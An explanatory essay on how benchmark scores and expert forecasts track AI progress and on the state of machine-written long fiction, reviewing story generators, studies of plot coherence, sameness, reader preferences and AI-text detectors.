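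In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC puzzles, small grids of coloured squares whose hidden rule most people can work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The foundation then released a harder edition, ARC-AGI-2, on which the leading systems again scored below 10% at first, and later ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with interactive games. Someone who looked only at the newest edition each time would see machines failing and miss their progress on the earlier ones.

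Scores on one benchmark can also change when the models do not. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in October 2023, tests whether models can fix 2,294 real problems in published software. The best model at the time fixed 2% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers check a sample. It discarded about two thirds of those problems, because the descriptions were too vague or the tests rejected valid solutions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33% on the new one. The harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, had an even larger effect. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 scored from 3% to 28% depending on the harness. By November 2025, when Anthropic reported 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, the models, the harnesses and the problems had all changed.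 Progress since 2023 was large, but the rise from 2% to 81% does not measure it exactly.

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar history. Models solved under 2% of the problems when it appeared in November 2024. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released version in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, to keep the benchmark difficult.

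When models score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Models that saturate a benchmark can solve its problems under test conditions, but they may still do badly at the work those problems represent. For example, a bug fix can pass every test but be so badly written that the project's programmers would reject it. Scores may also overstate ability because some of the problems appeared in the models' training text. Flawed questions can make scores understate ability instead. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, so its progress appears to stop before it has mastered the task.

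### When experts expected a machine-written bestseller

Forecasters see these scores and the products built on the models, and their predictions have changed a lot. Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Among other things, they ask when AI will be able to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...". An AI could meet this standard without publishing anything, because the question is only about ability.

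The first edition of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), reported even odds of AI writing a bestseller within 33 years, by 2049. Only 27 of the 352 respondents received this question. The respondents as a group expected a bestseller to take about as long as matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and nearly three times as long as a Top 40 pop song.

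In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to write a bestselling novel, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports even odds by 2034. It gives the 2016 forecast as 2059, ten years later than Grace's own figure, so the date had moved forward by either 15 or 25 years. It suggests that recent advances in language processing may explain the change. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that Zhang's team reworded many questions.

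Grace's team kept its original wording in the 2022 and 2023 editions of its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) plots the forecast dates for an AI-written bestseller on a chart that ends before 2040, so both editions brought the date forward by about a decade or more. Between the two editions, ChatGPT came out and the bestseller forecast moved forward more than any other on the chart.

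The fourth edition of the survey appeared in September 2026, 21 months after its respondents had answered in December 2024, so its forecasts were already old when published. The main question asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the year with even odds was 2042. It had been 2061 in the 2016 edition, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date came forward by about one year during six years in which training compute grew enormously, then by 13 years in a single year. The 2023 edition drew on more conferences, but researchers from the old and new conferences held similar views, so the change of sample does not explain the shift. The experts seem to have responded more to systems they could use than to the growth in compute. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents the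 leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which given probabilities would be reached. The first method put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. When Grace's team asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. A change in wording can thus shift a forecast more than eight years of progress did.

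Experts have not always predicted that progress would come too late. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 edition of the survey, and for 15 of them, respondents in the later editions gave later dates. The 2016 respondents expected a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and those of 2023 still placed it in the future. The forecast date for human-level machines in general has also returned almost to an earlier estimate. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found even odds between 2040 and 2050, though for the lower standard of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Experts' forecasts have most clearly been too late for writing and mathematics, where language models have improved fastest.

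Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, allow a rough comparison. One of its questions, *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), concerns the newspaper's best-seller list. In July 2025 the median answer was March 2029, and half of the predictions lay between late 2026 and early 2034. By August the median had moved to October 2029. This event should come later than the ability that Grace's surveys ask about, because the book also needs buyers and the public has to learn that a machine wrote it. The Metaculus forecasters still expected it sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected the ability itself.

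In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predictions, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. One unlikely event is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor, but both groups had also underestimated progress on several language-model benchmarks. The superforecasters' general skill did not keep them from expecting AI to advance too slowly.

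### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that people would keep recognizing progress late until artificial general intelligence had almost arrived. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky explains that people look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, while everyone else is trying to look calm. He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and less because it provides evidence of a fire.

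Yudkowsky argued that no alarm will warn of general AI, because no event short of its arrival will persuade everyone at once that it is near. His examples were people who misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction very unlikely three years before he built the first reactor. Yudkowsky said that experts judge a problem's difficulty by how hard it feels with their present tools, and it feels hard until shortly before someone solves it.

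Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms are a poor model, because people often ignore them, and groups often act on a danger without one as evidence accumulates or somebody makes the first move. Her own surveys offer some support for this. The 13-year shift in forecasts after ChatGPT was a large, shared change of mind, prompted by something nowhere near general AI. But it came late and did not produce agreement. In October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when machines would match a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% answered that such machines already exist, and 52% thought they would require a fundamental discovery. The sample is small and the definition loose, but this disagreement suggests Yudkowsky was right that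 general AI has no fire alarm.

According to the blog One Useful Thing, a company that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was planning for systems that could do about two hours of work, with many errors, but within a few months systems could do sixteen hours' worth. People therefore experience steady doubling as a series of shocks. Forecasters can avoid this by tracking the quantity that is doubling.

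### Soon or never

Machines can look incompetent at a task shortly before they succeed, but they look just as incompetent at tasks they will never do. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a score of zero today fits "soon" and "never" equally well. Drum's weak examples of AI therefore gave no reason to expect human-level AI soon. It is the same mistake to cite machines' failure to write a great novel as proof that they cannot or as a sign that they soon will.

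Other measurements can distinguish the two. For example, researchers could have two programs attempt the ten-token answers described earlier, and record both the share of wrong tokens and the share of fully correct answers.

| Year | Program A: wrong tokens | Program A: answers fully right | Program B: wrong tokens | Program B: answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
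| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 2% | 43% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% | 42% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 50% | 42% | 0.5% |

In the first two years, both programs would probably get no more than one question right on a test of 100, but their error rates already differ. Program A's error rate falls by a fifth every year, and anyone who extends that trend can predict even odds of a correct answer in year nine. Program B's improvements shrink from five points to two and then to less than one, because its error rate is approaching about 42%, the lowest its method can reach. By year three, an observer who knows the error rates has good reason to expect A to succeed and B to fail, while someone with only the scores would know that A was ahead but have much less idea of how far either had to go.

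Chess had such a trend for decades, as programs' ratings rose steadily while human champions kept beating them. Language models have one in their loss. Wei and colleagues note that researchers have followed its regular decline across more than seven orders of magnitude. But a steady fall cannot rule out a floor, so Program A might stop improving at 10% wrong, where it would get about a third of its answers right. The trend also helps only if the task depends on the quantity measured. A model that predicts the next word of existing novels more accurately is not necessarily better at planning a new one.

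Adding capacity and watching the errors is a more direct test. If ten times the training compute leaves the error rate unchanged under a smooth score, that is real evidence that the machine will never manage the task, at least with the present method. The flat scores on Word in Context were much weaker evidence, because accuracy can stay at chance while the model's probabilities shift, and GPT-3's developers drew the wrong conclusion from them. Before anyone claims a sudden ability, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact-match scoring with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompts, and looking inside the model for measures that change before the score does. These checks work equally well before anyone claims a permanent inability.

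For a book, the equivalent of a wrong token might be a contradiction in the plot, a passage an editor would cut, or a chapter that readers like less than a novelist's. The same people would have to count these in long texts by successive models, following the same instructions and without knowing which model wrote each text. If the count fell by a similar fraction with each generation, a good machine-written novel would probably be only years away. If each fall were smaller than the last and extra capacity made no difference, that would support the sceptics much more strongly than the poor quality of today's machine-written novels does.

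## How machines write at length and where the text fails

### Forty years of bad stories

James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN, one of the first programs to make up stories, as a graduate student at Yale and described it in his 1976 dissertation, *The Metanovel*. A user picked a few characters, such as a bear and a bird, and gave one of them a problem, such as hunger. The program searched for a plan to solve the problem, simulated each step and reported the events in simple English. It had only the rules Meehan gave it, and gaps in those rules led to absurd stories. In one, a hungry bear hears about a beehive in an oak tree, walks to the tree and eats the beehive. In another, an ant falls into a river and gravity drowns. Meehan had represented a fall as gravity moving the ant, which put gravity in the river too, and it drowned because it had no legs to swim with and no friends to pull it out.

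Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter, produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), which its publisher advertised as the first book written by a computer. The program filled sentence templates with words picked at random from lists, conjugated the verbs and reused some of the words later. The grammar was nearly perfect, but the pieces were short and didn't develop. Critics later argued that Chamberlain's templates were so elaborate that much of the prose was his.

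Selmer Bringsjord, the philosopher who thought fiction was a better test for machines than chess, and the computer scientist David Ferrucci built BRUTUS, a story-writing program they presented in a 1999 book. BRUTUS wrote about betrayal, which they had defined in formal logic. It set up characters whose goals and promises fitted the definition, simulated what they would do, and used grammars for plots and sentences to turn the events into a story. Its best-known story, about a doctoral student whose supervisor lets him down, reads like competent short fiction. But it is only about a page long, and Bringsjord and Ferrucci would have had to write another definition and more background knowledge by hand for a new theme.

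In 2013 the programmer Darius Kazemi started National Novel Generation Month, in which people spend November writing programs that generate 50,000 words. Length is almost the only rule, and one well-known entry repeats the word "meow" 50,000 times. Nick Montfort's *World Clock*, from the first year, describes a small incident somewhere in the world for each of the 1,440 minutes in a day. Entries like these reach novel length by leaving out plot.

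None of these programs would have written better on a faster computer. TALE-SPIN would have told the same stories faster, because its limit was the number of rules Meehan could write. In the waiting-time formula, *D* was infinite for these methods. Drum's lake analogy therefore doesn't fit the decades of bad machine fiction, and those decades are poor evidence that growing capacity eventually produces skill.

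That claim became testable with language models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) predicted each token from at most 1,024 earlier ones, or fewer than 800 words. In its most famous sample, it continued a news report about unicorns in the Andes. The prose was fluent, but the unicorns soon had four horns, and this was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI warned that the model also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-3 (2020) had over a hundred times as many parameters and could read twice as much text. Its developers reported that long passages still lost coherence and contradicted themselves, though it produced a convincing page much more often. Since the design had hardly changed, most of the improvement came from capacity.

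### What a book demands beyond a page

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) describes a collection of 600 recently published novels, which average 121,000 tokens. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, about a sixtieth of such a book, so by the seventh page it would have had no access to the first.

The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the text, because any two passages can conflict. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and a novel of 200 passages forms 19,900. A character who loses a hand in chapter 4 can't use both hands in chapter 30, and one who hasn't heard a secret can't act on it. The *p*ⁿ model leaves out this growth because it treats each passage as a separate step.

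A plot also needs early events that prepare for later ones. If a letter matters in the last chapter, someone has to receive it much earlier, but a language model writes from beginning to end and cannot go back to add the letter unless some other process makes it revise. The model must also keep going for 100,000 words and stop in the right place. Finally, the book needs variety. A reader may enjoy a comparison between silence and a held breath on one page but tire of it if the novel repeats it forty times.

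### From premise to scene

Present systems deal with these demands by breaking the work into stages. A typical one goes like this:

1. A user supplies a premise, and the model expands it into a plan with characters, a setting and an ending.
2. The model divides the plan into chapters and each chapter into scenes.
3. It writes one scene at a time. Its input is the plan for that scene, notes on the characters, a summary of the story so far and the last few pages in full.
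4. After each scene, it updates the notes and the summary.
5. In a revision pass, it compares the draft with the notes, lists contradictions and rewrites the passages that contain them.

Re3, which Kevin Yang and colleagues built in 2022, wrote stories of a few thousand words in much the same way. It also drafted several versions of each passage and kept the one that best fitted the plan and the preceding text.

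Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so a system could do without the summary. A summary is risky because whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter later. The colour of a coat may seem trivial until it identifies the murderer. But a model with the full text may still fail to use the right part of it, and most systems combine long input with notes.

Models can still fail when the work is divided into chapters. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) had models write four-chapter stories, with a separate instruction for each chapter. They dropped five other models after trials because the models stopped partway, repeated themselves or switched to another language.

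### Taking novels apart and putting them back together

In the staged method, the plan comes from instructions outside the model. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at the company Pageshift Entertainment tried to train planning into the model itself. They started from about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. Language models split each book's chapters into scenes, scored each scene from 0 to 100 on seven properties such as action, dialogue and pacing, and summarised it in short points. The models then combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and those into an outline of the whole book, with its story arcs, characters, the rules of its world and about 35 points on its prose style. Last, the models wrote a request that a user might have made for such a book.

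Language models reconstructed plans from finished novels, and a model with 14 billion parameters was then trained in the opposite direction. It learned to turn the request into an outline, the outline into a first chapter, and each later chapter's plan into scenes and then the human author's text. Plans make up about 39% of all the tokens, so the training covers decisions that come before the prose, which training on finished novels alone would leave out. Because the plans are reconstructions rather than the novelists' own, they contain no abandoned endings and no record of why one idea was chosen over another.

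For the evaluation, Zierstek and colleagues wrote 360 requests for books, mostly in modern genres. Another language model extracted goals, obstacles, open questions and similar features from the first chapter, usually from its first twelve paragraphs. Fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests.

| Test of the first chapter | Pageshift's model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of three other models |
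|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34% | 19% | 23% | 44% |
| The same goal stays active | 31% | 19% | 38% | 44% |
| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74% | 25% | 51% | 64% |
| A mystery remains unresolved | 32% | 7% | 6% | 16% |
| The initial situation is clear | 80% | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| The viewpoint stays under control | 89% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| The story gives a reason for exposition | 16% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

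Zierstek and colleagues say that their model outperforms GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. It beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests but Claude Opus 4.8 on only four, and it came first among the six models on three. More importantly, the tests don't measure how good the writing is. A rule can check that a question is still open at the end of the chapter, but not whether anyone would read on to find the answer, and a clumsy chapter could pass all seven tests. No human readers took part, and the comparison included no human novels, so we can't tell what score would count as the "human level" of the title. The company also designed the tests for its own model.

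The results for the rest of the book were weaker. On a scale where 100% means that a chapter fully carries out its plan, the first chapter scored 73%, the second 65% and the last 51%. Even before the model began the prose, its outline for original fiction scored only 54% for how well it kept to the short description the model had just written. In very long outputs, the model eventually began repeating itself and never recovered. Zierstek and colleagues judge that the model is not yet reliable enough to write whole books.

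They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. While the model was writing a chapter, about half of its attention went to material from before that chapter, including the plans. It was apparently still using its plans while departing from them, although attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that these departures improved the books, as they often do when novelists abandon their plans.

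### Scoring a whole book

Zierstek and colleagues could judge first chapters with little effort, but asking people to read hundreds of complete novels for every new model would take years. Yang and Jin looked for an automatic substitute for human readers. They compared language models' scores for novels with readers' ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and tried three ways of scoring a long text. The first scores each chapter, with a summary of what came before, and averages the results. The second keeps an overall assessment and revises it after every chapter. The third condenses the book into a plot summary, character descriptions and a few excerpts, and scores those.

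Averaging the chapters' scores and scoring a condensed version of the book both worked better than updating a verdict while reading. A commercial model could give the same book different scores on different runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. Scores from a small model that they trained on 176,000 reader reviews agreed with readers' judgments better than GPT-4o's scores did.

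Both of the better methods can miss faults that matter in machine fiction. If a thirty-chapter mystery never reveals the murderer, the fault may lower only the last chapter's score, which is a thirtieth of the average. A plot summary would show that the solution is missing, but it could make a tedious book sound exciting. The scoring methods were also trained on published novels, which have satisfied an editor or at least their authors. They may miss faults that are rare in such books but common in machine drafts, such as a scene repeated with different names.

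For now, researchers therefore know more about particular properties of machine fiction than about its overall quality.

### Stopping too soon

In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models from 2024 and 2025 kept to a requested length. Asked for a text of 100 sections, about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. LongWriter-8B, a model trained specifically for long outputs, averaged 6,320, with a standard deviation of 2,866 words between runs of the same request. Some models wrote a few sections and closed with a polite remark. Others skipped from an early section to the last. Every model failed when the request exceeded 50 sections.

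He and colleagues then changed how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked its tokens, without any further training. Their software blocked the token that ends a text until the model reached the last section. It also made the next section's heading more likely once the current section was long enough. The model then wrote 15,651 words on average, and the language model acting as judge gave it the same quality score as before, 86.7%. The model could therefore already write past the point where it used to stop, which fits other researchers' explanation that models stop early because developers fine-tune them on too few long answers.

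The test provides little evidence about whether the extra words were worth including. An automatic judge that gives the same mark to 445 words and to 15,651 may miss problems that appear in longer texts.

### Tidy plots and stated morals

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and machine stories, uses newer models. A language model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories from published books. Five models then wrote stories from the same prompts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged about 5,000 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as the order of events and how the plot is resolved. People mostly agreed with its answers in a sample of 240.

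| Property of the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| There are images of smell | 82% | 57% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

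Machine stories also had fewer flashbacks and other jumps in time than human ones. A person might open a mystery at the funeral and work back through several decades, while a model usually starts with the first clue and works forward to the solution. The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, a larger share than in stories from any other source, and Gemini set 88% of its stories in bleak and oppressive places.

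A program given only the answers about narrative, and none about style, scored 93% at telling human stories from machine ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising each kind. Russell and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite the clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, following examples from professional writers. The program's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Polishing the sentences of a machine-written story therefore leaves most of the difference between it and a human one in place.

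Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Editors had selected the human stories for publication, and the writers had presumably revised them, whereas the machine stories were unselected drafts. A prompt that summarizes a story's premise may also encourage a model to state the theme. Some of the differences aren't flaws in themselves, since plenty of readers like a single plot in which the heroine solves her own problem. Such features become a weakness mainly when nearly every story has them.

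### More atmosphere than action

Rohrbacher and colleagues found a related habit in how models describe places. They had four models, including OpenAI's GPT 4.1, continue the first sentences of 1,000 works of fiction in English and 1,000 in German. A classifier sorted every sentence by how it treats space. In action space, characters move around and use things. In perceived space, the surroundings create a mood through the senses.

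One of the books opens with a young woman entering a shabby room. In the original, her mother looks up from her sewing and the daughter lays a five-dollar bill on the table. GPT 4.1 continues with a stuffy scent of dust and distant rain, then has her look over the furniture. In the first fifteen sentences of the English stories, about 47% of GPT 4.1's sentences describe perceived space, compared with 19% of the human authors'. In German the figures are 38% and 19%. The gap persists in later chapters.

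The human texts are old (the English ones date from 1800 to 1920), and recent novelists may well write more atmospherically than Victorians did. But this can't fully explain the difference, because *StoryScope* found a similar excess of smells and symbolic settings when it compared newer models with more recent fiction.

### The same story again

A reader may find nothing wrong with one machine-written story and still be bored by the tenth, because the stories can be so alike. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured this sameness with 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request. They chose popular human stories of 200 to 300 words and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. A judge then compared a reference story with two others written for the same prompt and decided which of the two had the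 more similar plot.

If authorship made no difference, each candidate would win half the time. For most of the larger models, a candidate from the same model as the reference won 80 to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, the human candidate won only 31% of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a machine's version more than it resembled another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that models converge on an average story, which is fairly close to each human story but lacks the range of the human stories taken together.

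These figures come from an automatic judge, which agreed with human judges 82% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time. People saw the pattern too. Given a machine's story as the reference, they found another model's story closer to it than a person's story 91% of the time, though on only 28 sets of stories.

The design exaggerates the contrast because it pairs stories by the same model, while the human stories generally come from different people. A single novelist who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat herself. But using several models does not restore the variety, because the models also resemble one another. When the reference was a machine story, the human candidate won only 9 to 17% of the time. *StoryScope* found the same clustering in stories about twenty times as long. Of the six versions written to each prompt, the human one was the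 most unusual 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

The obvious remedies did little to make the stories more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories still resembled one another more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, changes the sentences much more than the plot, and it had little effect on most of the models they tried.

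### Which flaws have shrunk

Contradictions within a page have become much rarer since GPT-2. Models have also become better at controlling length. Those of 2024 often stopped before 1,000 words, while those in *StoryScope* wrote stories of around 5,000, though the two tests used different tasks. Some stylistic habits have become less common too, and Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than its predecessors. The newest evaluation still found problems with consistency across a whole book, but it used a small model, and larger ones might do better.

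Sameness has not followed this pattern. The larger commercial models in Thennal D K and Hatzel's test were among the most repetitive. The least repetitive of the ten models was an early training version of OLMo 3, a small open model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on example answers but had not yet trained it on people's preferences between answers. The versions with that later training were more repetitive. This makes sense if the people who compare answers judge one story at a time, because they can reward the more pleasing story but cannot penalise a model for telling it repeatedly.

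The habit of explaining everything may have a similar origin. Developers train assistants to be clear and to answer questions directly, and a novelist often has to do the opposite. Zierstek and colleagues avoided much of that training by starting from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Their small model left a mystery open in 32% of its first chapters, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 7% and 6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since they also trained their model on thousands of novels.

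This complicates premise 3, that more capacity yields more skill. The premise has held for fluency and for coherence over a few pages. If sameness and over-explanation come from what developers reward, more computing power will not remove them and could make them worse, but a change in training could remove them quickly, without any further doublings. None of these studies tested a model released since July 2026, so we can't learn from them whether such a change has begun.

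## What readers, prize juries and publishers have accepted

To learn whether people would rather read machine fiction than a person's, researchers need readers who don't know which is which, because counting features such as subplots and smells doesn't measure preference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran such a test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers clearly preferred the human passages when the models were given only instructions and examples. When a model had also been trained on the books of the author it was imitating, the same experts slightly preferred the machine's passages.

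### Fifty authors, 450 words

The human writers were 28 people from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They imitated 50 well-known authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, for $75 a passage. Three of them imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. They worked with no time limit from twenty excerpts of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

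Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and wrote 50 passages each. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors on the list. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into its author's words. The researchers left out of the training text any passages that the human writers had imitated, and checked that the copies' output didn't reuse phrases from the books.

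The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online. To judge quality, they compared a human passage with a machine passage and chose the better written one. To judge style, they also saw the famous author's own passage and chose the closer imitation. The table shows the share of choices that went to the machine.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
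|---|---|---|
| Experts, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, on style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The first column converts these into shares, which sound less dramatic. On style, for example, experts chose the machine's passage 74% of the time. Those are odds of about three to one, but the published odds ratio is 8.16 because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

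The experts' preference for the quality of the fine-tuned passages was small, with a 95% interval of 52% to 63%. It also rests on only 30 machine passages, one for each author, each compared with three human passages. But the experts mostly agreed about which passage in a pair was better, so they clearly preferred the machine passage in some pairs and the human passage in others. General readers agreed only slightly more often than chance, and their 70% combines very different tastes.

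Ginsburg is a law professor, and the paper argues that fine-tuning a model to emulate one author should not count as fair use of that author's books. A strong result helps that argument, but the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them little room to choose favourable figures afterwards.

Fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict without making the model any larger. The rise from 27% to 58% equals about 230 points on the Elo scale, nearly as much as chess programs gained from ten times the computing power, though the comparison is loose because the first figure pools three models and 50 authors. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost only $25 to $276 per author. The amount of text in an author's complete works made no clear difference to the results. These results fit the suspicion that the flaws of machine prose come partly from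 how developers train their assistants. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the passages that a detection program rated most machine-like, and clichés explained about a sixth of that tendency. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

### What the passages leave out

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a language model cannot yet, on its own, write long narratives that balance coherence, quality, consistent themes and plot over thousands of words. They add that it is "merely a matter of time", but their experiment provides no evidence for or against that prediction. They defend their use of short passages by arguing that voice and style have to hold up on every page, and that people also write novels piece by piece. They think a model could already produce a long book from such pieces if a person guided it.

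A 100,000-word novel would need more than 220 of them, and a reader who sees only one can't judge how they would fit together. More importantly, the instructions specified what should happen, using events the researchers had taken from a page by the famous author, so neither the writers nor the models had to do the inventing and planning that a novel depends on.

The human competitors were also imitating someone else. The experiment did not compare the machine's imitation of Han Kang with a new page by Han Kang, or with a page that one of the 28 writers had written in their own voice. The fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything the author had published, while the writers' instructions contained twenty excerpts. The machine won at imitation, which is useful to a publisher who wants more writing in a successful author's style, but this is weaker evidence on whether a machine could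 become an author whom others imitate.

The cost comparison is also incomplete. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, while the median cost of the machine's raw text was $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the $81 excludes the work of turning that text into a publishable book. Paying an editor to spend six months on that work would use up most of the saving.

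### General readers before experts

In earlier comparisons, expert judges rated machine writing below human writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and other colleagues had experienced writers judge 48 short stories on fourteen tests of creativity. The machine-written stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as stories from the *New Yorker*. But in the same year, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that ordinary readers could not tell GPT-3.5's imitations of famous poets from the real poems, and on the whole rated the imitations higher.

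In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a blind quiz of human and machine passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the machine passages. These readers chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the public, but as a group they had no general preference for the human passages.

The date at which machines "write as well as people" therefore depends on who is judging. General readers already preferred the quality of writing from prompted 2024 models, while experts preferred machine writing only after the models were fine-tuned. As in the chess example, a small gain in skill can shift scores near 50% considerably, so newer models could score well above the experts' 58% and the quiz's 54% without any jump in skill.

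### What a detector's score can establish

Outside experiments, nobody labels texts as human or machine writing, and the disputes of 2026 centered on AI detectors. These programs estimate the probability that a language model wrote a text. A detector is trained on many examples of human and machine writing, then checks a new text for the features of machine writing. It has no information about how the author worked.

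Chakrabarty and colleagues ran two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on their passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and GPTZero flagged 91%, but for the fine-tuned model the figures were 3% and 0%. A low score therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because anyone willing to spend about $80 on fine-tuning can probably generate text that gets one.

A high score is better evidence, but its strength depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. Pangram flagged none of the human passages, though a detector that gets 150 passages right could still have a true error rate as high as 2%. The chance that a flagged story is machine-written also depends on how common such entries are. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 stories and the detector catches 97% of the machine-written ones.

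| Machine-written stories | Human stories wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged stories that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 49 | 10 | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 17% |

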